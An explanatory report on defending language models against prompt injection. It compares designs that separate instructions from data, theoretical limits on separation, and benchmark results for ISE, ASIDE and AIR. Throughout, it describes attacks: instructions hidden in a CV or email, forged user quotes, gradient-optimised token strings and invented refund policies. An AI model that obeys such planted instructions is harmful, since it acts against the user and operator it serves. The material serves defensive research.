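# Language models with separate pathways for instructions and data: what they would cost and whether labs would train them

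## The problem, and four ways to separate instructions from data inside a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes instructions into material that the software will pass to the model, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a candidate's CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, the model may do that instead of scoring it.

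The attack works because a standard model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. Several research groups have tried to make the model itself handle trusted and untrusted text differently. Trusted text comes from the user and from the operator, the company that runs the application, and the model may follow instructions in it. Untrusted text, such as web pages, emails and tool results, is material the model should only process. The tests published so far concern retrofits, in which researchers add the separation to a finished model by training it further. They used open models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, small to mid-sized by 2026 standards.

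### How a language model reads text

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this table as having one row for every token in the vocabulary, with each row a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The word "send" therefore enters the model as the same list of numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in an email. The model also tracks each token's position, but not who wrote it.

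The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a step called attention lets tokens draw information from one another, and several units called heads carry it out in parallel. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. For the token at hand, a head computes a query vector q. For every token up to that point it also computes a key and a value, which it stacks into the tables K and V. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, write the rest of the calculation as:

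a = softmax(qKᵀ / √d), output = aV

Here d is the length of the vectors. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for how much that token matters, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that the score depends on the content of the two tokens and has no term for where either of them came from.

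The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these calculations. Training sets them, and they stay the same while the model is in use. In many models, every token passes through the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, instead has several alternative blocks of parameters in a layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The router normally chooses experts based on the token's internal representation, which has no fixed entry for the token's source.

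Chat applications supply the missing structure with role tags, which are markers in the text that show whether what follows is a system message (the operator's standing instructions), a user message, the output of a tool, or the model's own earlier reply. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system messages take priority over user messages, and that the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands. Developers train models to follow this ranking, as OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes, but nothing in the architecture enforces it.

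### Why role tags do not settle what a model obeys

Suppose Maria asks her assistant, which can read and send email, to summarise the latest email from her colleague Tom. The email reads: "I have booked the venue for Thursday. Please reply to confirm that you will bring the projector." The assistant should tell Maria that Tom wants a confirmation. It should not send the confirmation itself, because Maria never asked it to and may not be planning to bring the projector. Tom means no harm, but an attacker would exploit the same weakness to ask for something worse.

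A role tag in front of the email marks it as tool output, but the tag is only a few more tokens in the same stream. If Maria had typed "Please reply to confirm" herself, the embeddings would have been identical, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text whose words they are. Wu and colleagues argue that the signal is likely to fade over a long document because so few tokens carry it, and that attackers who learn the markers can exploit them. An application can strip the genuine markers out of incoming text, but imitations in ordinary characters are harder to remove. *SecPO* (2026), a method for training models against prompt injection, still includes such imitations among the attacker's options.

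Ye and colleagues measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied the probe to text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, text written in the style of a user but placed inside a tool tag registered as 88 percent user and 9 percent tool. In a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct tags and 83 percent with no tags.

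These readings also correlated with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 percent where it found the most. A second experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers rephrased text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. They conclude that role tags were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture", in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026).

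More training on the tags does not necessarily help. *The Illusion of Role Separation* reports that models trained this way often identified a role by the type of task or by how close it was to the start of the text. A model that relies on position will pass every test in which the trusted instruction comes first.

Part of the difficulty is that the right behavior depends on the task. If Maria had written "read Tom's email and do what he asks", sending the confirmation would have been right. Shilov and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases where outside content is meant as data, as in a summary or a search for facts. Separation also doesn't correct false data, so if Tom's email gives the wrong day, the summary will too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the broader point that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does, for instance through the values the agent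 passes to a tool, even when it follows no outside instruction.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Early web applications built queries in the language SQL by pasting in whatever the visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could run their own commands. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes the fix, called prepared statements. The programmer writes the query in advance with placeholders, and the database fills these with the visitor's text without ever interpreting it as a command. Red Hat wants applications to declare the division between instructions and data to language models in the same way. *ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), draws the same parallel and adds another, the separation of executable from non-executable memory in computers.

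David C considers the comparison dangerous because a database engine has a definite rule for what counts as an instruction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. A safeguard therefore has no inherent distinction between instructions and data to enforce. In his view, detecting injections, training models to rank instructions and highlighting the data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, and prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He advises treating the model as a component that outsiders can always confuse, and limiting what it can do.

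The objection is a good one, but it applies to some designs more than others. Prepared statements work because the database fixes the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives and doesn't need to understand that text. A language model must understand Tom's email to summarise it, and it uses the same knowledge of English to understand Maria's request. The application can still declare where text comes from, as it can with SQL, by labelling the source of each token through a channel that no email can write to. How far those labels constrain the model depends on how the designers use them.

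### Four designs

Every design needs a source label, a tag that the application sets outside the text to record where each token came from. Tom can write anything in his email, including a forged role tag, but he cannot change the email's label. Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling takes no judgement about content, because the application already knows whether a passage came from the operator, the user or an outside document. Zverev and colleagues use two labels, for instructions and data, while Zhang and colleagues use four, for operator, model, user and outside source.

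The designs differ in how much of the model's computation the label governs, and the order below runs from least to most.

Source marking changes a token's internal representation, or embedding, before it reaches the first layer. Wu and colleagues learn a list of numbers for each role and add it to the embedding of every token in that role. They took the idea from BERT, an older language model that used the same method to mark which segment of its input each token belonged to. Zverev and colleagues rotate the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle. Either way, the later layers receive a different representation for "send" in Tom's email than for "send" in Maria's request, though the model still has to learn what the difference implies. Both groups added the marking to existing models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

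Attention restriction adds a term to the attention score that depends on the labels of the two tokens. It can make chosen heads attend less to untrusted text or, as a hard mask, block attention to it entirely. This method, too, can be added to existing models. Shilov and colleagues added it to GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in these tests, and Zhang and colleagues combined it with source marking.

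With separate experts, trusted and untrusted tokens pass through different sets of parameters, chosen by each token's label rather than by a router as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The two kinds of tokens still interact in the attention step. A developer could presumably try to retrofit a finished model by duplicating its experts and training the copies separately, but no published model appears to divide its experts by trust.

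Separate encoders go furthest in keeping instructions and data apart. A separate network reads the untrusted text, and only its output reaches the rest of the model, through a narrow interface. The idea has appeared in papers and on AI safety forums. In one forum proposal, the trusted prompt and the untrusted input each have their own encoder, and a third network, the decoder, writes the answer while consulting the two through different attention heads. The argument for such a large change is that attackers search for rare failures, and a model trained to be 99.99 percent reliable still fails on one input in ten thousand. According to the same proposal, developers may find the change too drastic to make for security alone, and the resulting model would be better suited to scanning suspicious text than to general reasoning. This design is also the furthest from something labs could switch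 on in a current model, because they would have to add a new network and then train the existing model to use its output.

The four ways are listed roughly in order of strength. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof that perfect protection is impossible when instructions and data share one pipeline. The proof exempts hard attention masks and separate encoders, but not separate experts. A strict mask may therefore protect better than separate experts, even though it divides less of the model.

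### What labs do instead

Most current defences don't change the model's architecture. One approach is to train a standard model to ignore injections. *SecPO* puts untrusted data in a separate message type and trains the model on simulated attacks until it follows only the trusted prompt. OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against defending models that improve along with it. Retrofits of the four designs involve similar training, and Shilov and colleagues took their recipe from a defence of this kind. But a trained standard model must infer the source of text from tokens in the stream, while the separated designs feed a source label directly into the computation.

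Other protection comes from ordinary security software around the model, such as filters, restricted permissions and isolated machines. Meta uses both kinds for Muse, its personal agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a model trained to be aware of prompt injection, inside a system designed on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, never receives real passwords, and reaches the outside world only through a checkpoint that it cannot override.

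No lab appears to have announced a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with any of the four designs built in. Labs disclose little about the internals of their leading models, so an unannounced use is possible. The 2026 literature still treats the designs as prospects. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists attention that accounts for the source of text as a possible research direction, and Red Hat speculates that model vendors might support built-in rotations if the technique becomes more standard.

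### What a lab would have to pay

The most visible requirement is the compute needed to add a design to a finished model or to train a new model with it from the start. The design also adds compute to every answer the model gives. This addition should be close to zero for a rotation of embeddings and larger for a second network that has to read each incoming document.

Labelled data is another expense. Zverev and colleagues retrofitted their models using about 52,000 examples that already separated instructions from input. The web text used in the main phase of training has no such labels, so a lab that wanted separation from the start would have to create them or do without them in that phase.

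The loss of capability is harder to estimate. A model that cannot draw on Tom's email cannot summarise it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that overly aggressive suppression degrades performance on ordinary tasks. Testing an unfamiliar architecture would also delay a lab while its competitors release new models every few months.

The last part falls on the lab's customers, whose applications would have to label every passage they send. Red Hat considers this a benefit because application designers know better than the model's developer which sources deserve trust. But labeling can be awkward. If Maria pastes Tom's email into her own message, the trusted message now contains untrusted text, and the application has to detect where her words stop and his begin.

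## What theory says separation can and cannot guarantee

The costs of separation would be easier to justify if it guaranteed protection. In June 2026, Pant and colleagues concluded that perfect protection is impossible in a shared pipeline. Their proof combines a formula for how well anyone can tell trusted from untrusted text, an observation about attention, and an argument about what training can establish. It proves less than their conclusion suggests, but it helps show what each design would have to change.

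### The property the proof is about

Pant and colleagues single out a group of outputs that they call control-authoritative. These are the model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool, write to memory or send a request down a particular policy route. Their security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, lets these decisions depend on what an untrusted text means but not on how someone has encoded it. Write s for the trusted prompt, u and u′ for two untrusted texts, and C for the probabilities of the various control decisions. The property requires:

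C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ have the same meaning

Suppose Tom's email reaches Maria's assistant twice, once in plain English and once in base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. The assistant may reply or not, but it must make the same choice both times. It must also make that choice if the email uses look-alike letters from another alphabet or ends with a meaningless string of characters. The paper cites published examples of meaningless strings that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

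The property does not guarantee safety against prompt injection, and a safe assistant may lack it. An assistant that did whatever Tom's emails asked, in every encoding, would satisfy it but be unsafe. An assistant that read the plain email but refused to open the base64 version would violate it even with no attack. Pant and colleagues still regard it as a minimum for agents, because anything weaker would let an attacker change a decision by re-encoding the same text.

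### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

The first step asks how reliably anyone could work out the source of a text from its representation inside the model. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

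As a simplified example, suppose the model reads every passage as either a command or content. It reads 90 percent of trusted passages as commands, and 20 percent of untrusted ones. The distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the lowest error rate is ½(1 − 0.7) = 0.15. The best rule treats passages read as commands as trusted and the rest as untrusted. It misjudges 10 percent of trusted passages and 20 percent of untrusted ones, an average of 15 percent.

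Attackers, however, can make their text look like a command. If every untrusted passage is disguised this way, the distance shrinks to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the lowest error rate rises to 45 percent, little better than tossing a coin. The paper includes a version of the formula for such attackers. It predicts, but does not prove, that the error grows with the attacker's resources.

A model can tell instructions from data perfectly only if the two distributions never overlap. They do overlap at the input of a standard model, because "send" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62 to 82 percent of the tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

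The paper assumes, rather than derives, that the representations of instructions and data overlap in later layers, where the model makes its decisions. It argues that without overlap a model could not process both kinds of text in the same space. That does not follow, because a model could reserve one number in every representation for the source label and leave the others unchanged. The representations of the two kinds of text would then never coincide, yet the same layers could process both.

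The paper's measurements do not establish the assumption either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between system prompts and user messages grew from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank to 0.76 at layer 31. But these figures are maximum mean discrepancies, a different measure of distance that can be small even when two distributions never overlap. The role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues support the assumption better, because a text's style outweighed its tag in all four models they compared. The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary models with role tags, but it may not hold for models that receive source labels.

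### Any attention opens a path

The second step concerns the attention calculation. When the model is about to decide whether to send an email, the weighted average in each head splits into two parts:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ over trusted tokens + Σ aⱼvⱼ over untrusted tokens

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is its value. If a head puts 95 percent of its weight on Maria's request and 5 percent on Tom's email, the email still contributes to the state from which the model computes its output. Softmax gives every token some positive weight, so only a hard mask can reduce the email's contribution to exactly zero. A model that masked the email everywhere could not use it at all.

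An email can contribute to a model's decision without controlling it, because later layers may not use what the email adds. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models that had instructions to act as a financial service. Both models refused all the harmful requests, although the injected text changed the length and framing of their replies.

This step matters most for source marking. Marking can remove the overlap at the input, and in ASIDE, the rotation method of Zverev and colleagues, a probe could tell the two kinds of token apart perfectly from the start. The attention path stays open, though, and some attacks on ASIDE still succeeded. Pant and colleagues list ASIDE among the designs to which their theorem does not apply, but they require such designs to have a tag that survives unchanged through every layer. ASIDE rotates the embeddings once and relies on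 training to preserve the distinction after that.

### What training can establish

The last step is that training cannot cover every way to encode a message. Tom's request could appear in any language, with any spelling, followed by any meaningless string. Training includes a finite number of these versions, so there is always another that the model has never seen, and behaving correctly on the training examples cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly on that one.

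It does not follow that the property must fail for some unseen version, as the proof then concludes. A model may have learned the right rule even though no finite set of examples can demonstrate it, and a model that never used a tool, never refused a request and never wrote to memory would satisfy the property trivially. The argument supports only the narrower claim that nobody can certify that a model has the property from its performance on examples alone. This limit matters to a lab that wants to promise its customers protection, but it applies to almost anything that learns from examples, including the parts of a separated model that depend on training.

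### The designs outside the theorem

The theorem by Pant and colleagues covers only systems without enforced separation. By definition, this exempts separate encoders, typed attention (including hard masks), and external policy engines, which are software outside the model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Pant and colleagues do not prove that any of the three is safe, and each can still fail.

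With separate encoders, what separation can guarantee depends largely on what the second network sends to the decoder. If it sends a detailed representation of Tom's email, the decoder has to learn not to follow any instructions in it, and the argument about finite training applies again.

A hard mask can stop the email from affecting a decision directly but still let it do so indirectly. Suppose the assistant summarizes Tom's email before deciding what to do next. In the usual setup of Shilov and colleagues, the model's own output counts as trusted, so a command copied from the email into the summary would be labeled as trusted when the assistant makes its decision.

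An external policy engine can approve the right action with the wrong details. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. The order record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund either way, so a check on which tools it uses finds nothing unusual. Across 90 such cases and five models, attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time without a defence and 15.4 percent with a tool policy. The researchers point out that isolating text or tracking its origin does not show whether it is true, or whether its author had the authority to settle the question.

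### The case against separation as a goal

Some researchers conclude from cases like these that separation is the wrong target. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make this argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Sahar Abdelnabi had earlier helped to define a formal measure of separation in Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*

Their central example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the assistant should act on the email depends on whether the approval is genuine, not on whether the email contains an instruction. A defence that stops outside text from ever influencing actions would keep the assistant from acting even when the approval is genuine. Much of agents' ordinary work also depends on outside instructions, such as stored memories or files that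 describe how to do a task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose to judge actions by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. On this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. The conditions are crucial in the refund case, because the payment is appropriate only if the head of department actually approved it.

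Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. One of them reviewed all 45 injection tasks in two widely used benchmarks and found a plausible legitimate version of each. For example, forwarding a login code to an outsider could be theft or a favour to a trusted partner, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording of the request.

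Suppose two situations look identical to the assistant, but the approval for a payment is genuine in one and forged in the other. The assistant must then pay with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly pays the forger with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to one. For example, an assistant that pays 90 percent of the time pays 90 percent of forgers and turns away 10 percent of honest claimants. No architecture can reduce the sum of the two error rates while the situations look the same to the assistant.

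The paper's experiments are weaker evidence against separation than this argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails and asked two models only to summarise them. Llama-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to about half. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained against prompt injection, did so for 85 to 88 percent. But separation should prevent a model from sending a reply that only the email invited. The result therefore shows that SecAlign's training failed to separate the user's request from the emails in this setting, and the experiment included no model with source labels.

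The same is true of the paper's strongest attack, in which an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised message. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1 percent for the original emails. The attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it inside the email. A source label would mark that quotation as part of the email, even though it was attributed to the user.

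Another of their findings does point to a drawback. A model that has learned to ignore injected commands may also stop warning people about them. When the user asked the model to flag suspicious emails, Llama flagged 90 percent of the injections and SecAlign flagged 55 percent. Shilov and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-OSS-20B and found that the rate fell from 11 to 3 percent with their attention restriction.

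Defenders of separation can reply that it was never meant to handle every case. Shilov and colleagues themselves give software installation as a task where the agent must follow outside instructions, and they present separation as one component among several. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separation is justified for simple uses.

One reply to the formal argument is to make the two situations look different. The assistant could check a cryptographic signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask Maria. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that this removes the ambiguity wherever a check exists, and that their theorem does not show that every application has ambiguous pairs. But they argue that attackers can keep inventing new claims, and each check covers only some of them.

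The objection is right that separation alone cannot secure an agent, but source labels are still necessary. Judging whether a speaker has the authority to approve a refund requires knowing who is speaking, and, as Siu and colleagues argue, the text alone cannot show who that is.

### How much a narrow interface can guarantee

The strongest guarantees come from limiting how much information can pass from untrusted text to the rest of the model. Suppose Maria asks which day Tom has booked the venue for, and a separate encoder reads the email but can pass on only a day of the week. An attacker can still make it pass on the wrong day. But the rest of the model can receive only seven different messages, so for that request a developer could test all seven in advance and would not have to rely on finite training to cover untested cases.

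As the interface widens, the number of possible messages quickly becomes too large to test. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 different messages, which a developer could still test, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰, and a free-text summary allows even more. Even the seven-day interface does not guarantee a correct answer, though it limits what an attacker can cause. It would not satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control, because the encoder might read "Thursday" correctly in plain English and wrongly in base64.

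A related theorem shows the same tension in filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly must also leave unchanged some prompt on the edge of the safe region. It therefore cannot make every output strictly safe. Replacing every prompt with the same harmless one would make every output safe, but the model would then give everyone the same answer. The theorem does not cover changes to the model's architecture, where the extreme case is an encoder that passes on no information.

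Softer restrictions can also hurt performance when a task depends on outside instructions. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which agents must sometimes follow harmless instructions from third parties. The attention restriction of Shilov and colleagues cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.3-70B on this benchmark from 18.5 to 1.4 percent, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 33.7 to 18.3 percent. SecAlign completed 41.7 percent of the tasks with an attack success rate of 5.4 percent, so resistance to attacks does not always reduce task completion this much.

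The loss of usefulness is hardest to avoid in tasks like software installation. If Maria asks her assistant to follow a project's installation page, the commands on the page have to reach the part of the model that acts. The application could label the page as trusted for that task, but then it would also be trusting any command an attacker had added. An interface narrow enough to block the attacker's commands would also keep the assistant from installing unfamiliar software.

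## Experiments that mark each token with its source

Researchers have tested three versions of source marking: Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), ASIDE and Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR). All three made injections less likely to succeed in their designers' own tests, in which the model answered a single request. But when researchers added ASIDE to a model that can work as an agent, the model stopped using its tools in most tasks.

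### Three ways to mark a token

All three methods derive the marked version of a word's embedding from the one the model already has. A more direct method would be to learn two embeddings for every word, one for instructions and one for data, but Zverev and colleagues rejected this because it would double the size of the embedding table and require a large amount of labelled text.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and "send" were (3, 1). (In Llama 3.1 8B an embedding has 4,096.) ISE adds a vector that depends on the token's role:

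marked embedding = e(token) + s(role)

Wu and colleagues use four roles: system, user, data and model output. The model learns a vector for each role during fine-tuning, along with its other parameters. If the vector for data were (0.5, −1), "send" in Tom's email would enter the model as (3.5, 0).

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

"Send" becomes (−1, 3) in Tom's email but remains (3, 1) in Maria's request. The two vectors have the same length and are at a right angle, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. ASIDE splits a full embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair this way. The angle is fixed, so the method adds no parameters.

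The rotation also preserves how the words of the email relate to one another. If "post" is (2, 1), its product with "send" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and after both rotate it is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7. But the rotation changes how Tom's words relate to Maria's. The product of "send" with itself is 10 when neither copy is rotated and 0 when only one is, so a model that has already been trained has to relearn how to connect the request with the email.

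AIR comes from two researchers at Nvidia, Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. They suspected that a mark made only at the input loses its effect as the token passes through the layers, so they add a new one at each layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ(kᵢ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the representation of token i as it enters layer j, kᵢ is the token's source label, and sⱼ is a learned table of vectors specific to layer j. The model adds one more vector after the last layer. With three labels, Llama 3.1 8B needs (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 extra parameters, about 0.4 million, or 0.005 percent of the total. Kariyappa and Suh compare this to how models track word order. Early models added position information once, at the input, and many later ones supply it in every layer.

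### ISE's gains and a failed repeat

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions and then attacked it with four kinds of injected command to print "hacked". The attacks succeeded 49.4 percent of the time on average with special delimiter tokens around the data, and 33.7 percent with ISE. Most of the improvement came from one attack, in which the injected text contains a made-up answer to the user's question followed by a new command. Its success rate fell from 92.8 to 59.6 percent. General ability hardly changed. The win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older model, went from 72.7 to 72.1 percent.

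ISE's advantage shrank when the training data included attacks, because delimiters alone then cut the average attack success rate to 0.8 percent. On variants that put the injection at both the beginning and the end of the data, ISE still lowered the rate from 17.1 to 9.7 percent. Wu and colleagues caution that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

Zverev and colleagues later trained ISE on the same model, with similar data, and ran the same four attacks. The ordinary model followed 45.3 percent of the injections, and the ISE model followed 44.2 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two tests comes from the made-up answer attack. It is unclear why the ISE model resisted this attack 40 percent of the time in the first test but only about 1 percent in the second.

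A third group, Bolliger and Jäger (2026), used ISE as one part of a system with five levels of authority in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They found that ISE mainly affected how readily the model refused requests, and had less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts between levels. Adding a learned vector at the input therefore looks like a weak way to mark a token's source.

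### The separation score

Much of the evidence for ASIDE uses a measure from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, the 2024 paper by an overlapping team. Its dataset, SEP, has 9,160 examples. Each contains an instruction, some data and an unrelated extra request whose answer would include a telltale word. The researchers run the model twice, once with the extra request among the instructions and once inside the data. The model should follow it in the first position and ignore it in the second. They compute two numbers:

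utility = share of extra requests followed among the instructions

separation = share of those that the model ignores when they appear in the data

Suppose a model follows 60 of 100 extra requests when they appear among the instructions, and 15 of those 60 when they appear in the data. Its utility is 60 percent. It ignores the other 45 in the data, so its separation score is 45/60, or 75 percent. The two scores need to be read together because a model that has become worse at following any instruction can get a high separation score.

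### What ASIDE achieved in its first tests

Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started from base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, and trained them for three passes through about 51,800 examples of instructions with good answers, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions on the same examples, with delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. Any difference between the two versions should come from the rotation.

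Separation scores rose in all six models. The smallest gain was 12.3 points, in Llama 2 7B (from 68.7 to 81.0 percent), and the largest was 44.1 points, in Mistral 7B. Mistral's gain is the most doubtful, because its utility on the same dataset fell from 45.0 to 25.3 percent. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle measure, and Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's utility also fell, from 70.3 to 63.0 percent, while Qwen 3 8B's rose from 58.9 to 66.3 percent. No model's AlpacaEval score changed by more than 3 points. The choice of angle also seems to matter, since 90 degrees gave the highest separation of the eight angles the researchers tried on Qwen 3 8B.

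They then tested the models on two collections of attacks. BIPIA hides commands in emails, web pages, tables and code, and StruQ is the "hacked" test that Wu and colleagues used. The average attack success rates were:

| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution (injection at the end) | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution (injection at both ends) | 45% | 36% |

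The improvement varied widely between models. In the last row, almost all of it comes from Qwen 3 and Mistral. The mean for the other four models fell only from 50.2 to 49.4 percent, and the rate for Llama 2 7B rose. Llama 2 7B also barely improved on the in-distribution test (44.3 to 43.7 percent), and Llama 2 13B became more vulnerable to injections in code (14.8 to 17.3 percent). Qwen 3's rate on the in-distribution test fell from 47.0 to 8.1 percent, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the ordinary version's results had a standard deviation of 29 points across three runs.

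ASIDE helped less when a user tried to override the operator's rules. Attack success fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks and by 2.7 on a third, and did not change on a fourth. All these tests used attacks fixed in advance, so they do not show how well ASIDE would resist an attacker who had studied it.

### Whether the model uses the mark

A model could learn to undo the rotation in its first few layers and then work as it did before. To check for this in Llama 3.1 8B, Zverev and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the examples the data was itself an instruction, so the probes could not rely on wording. Probe accuracy was perfect at the input for both ISE and ASIDE. In later layers, accuracy for ISE fell to roughly that of the ordinary model, while ASIDE kept the highest accuracy of the methods compared.

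Another probe detected activity typical of instructions in 39 percent of the tokens in injected requests in the ordinary model, and in 15 percent with ASIDE. The researchers also compared the internal activity of each marked model with that of the ordinary one, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity started near 0 for ASIDE, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and ended around 0.7. It rose above 0.9 for ISE, which suggests that the model cancelled more of the added vector than of the rotation.

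These measurements show that information about the source persists, but not that the model acts on it. An intervention gives better evidence that it does. The researchers took 1,000 examples with an injected request in the data and replaced the request's rotated embeddings with unrotated ones. The model followed the request almost twice as often, even though the text was the same, so the rotation causes some of the model's resistance to injected requests.

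### Marking at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh tested AIR under harder conditions. After ordinary instruction training, they trained three models on simulated injections, using either supervised or preference training. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate good answers, while preference training teaches it to favour the answer to the user's request over the answer to the attacker's. They trained versions with delimiters and with ISE the same way.

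Against simple, prewritten attacks all the trained versions were almost perfect, with success rates of 1 percent or less. The differences appeared under a gradient attack, in which an attacker with full access to the model starts from 100 random tokens and keeps changing them to make the desired output more likely. The success rates, which the researchers estimated from the probability of that output, were:

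| Model | Training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR has the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report a 1.6- to 9.2-fold reduction compared with the next best method, but in the last row the reduction is only about 1.4-fold. That row matters most for a lab because it combines the largest model with the better training method. Most of the protection there comes from the training, and AIR removes part of the remaining vulnerability.

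Utility usually fell only slightly. The largest drop on AlpacaEval was 4.2 percent, for Llama 3.1 8B with supervised training. On SEP, AIR with preference training had the best combination of utility and separation, but with supervised training it sometimes followed fewer legitimate instructions than a model with no defence. The attack ran for only 50 steps against the supervised models and 200 against the others, so a longer attack might do better. Kariyappa and Suh did not test multi-turn conversations or tool use, and none of these results compares AIR directly with ASIDE.

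### ASIDE on a model that uses tools

In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues reported adding ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B to compare it with their own attention restriction. Three of ASIDE's designers were on the team, which makes a careless implementation less likely. The team tried eight versions, varying the training data, the training method and which tokens to rotate, and chose the one with the best balance of security and utility.

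On the single-turn SEP test, the original model followed 71.3 percent of the injected requests, while the chosen version followed 8.7 percent. The chosen version scored about as well as the original on exam questions asked without examples. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, it got 71.7 percent, compared with 72.0 for the original.

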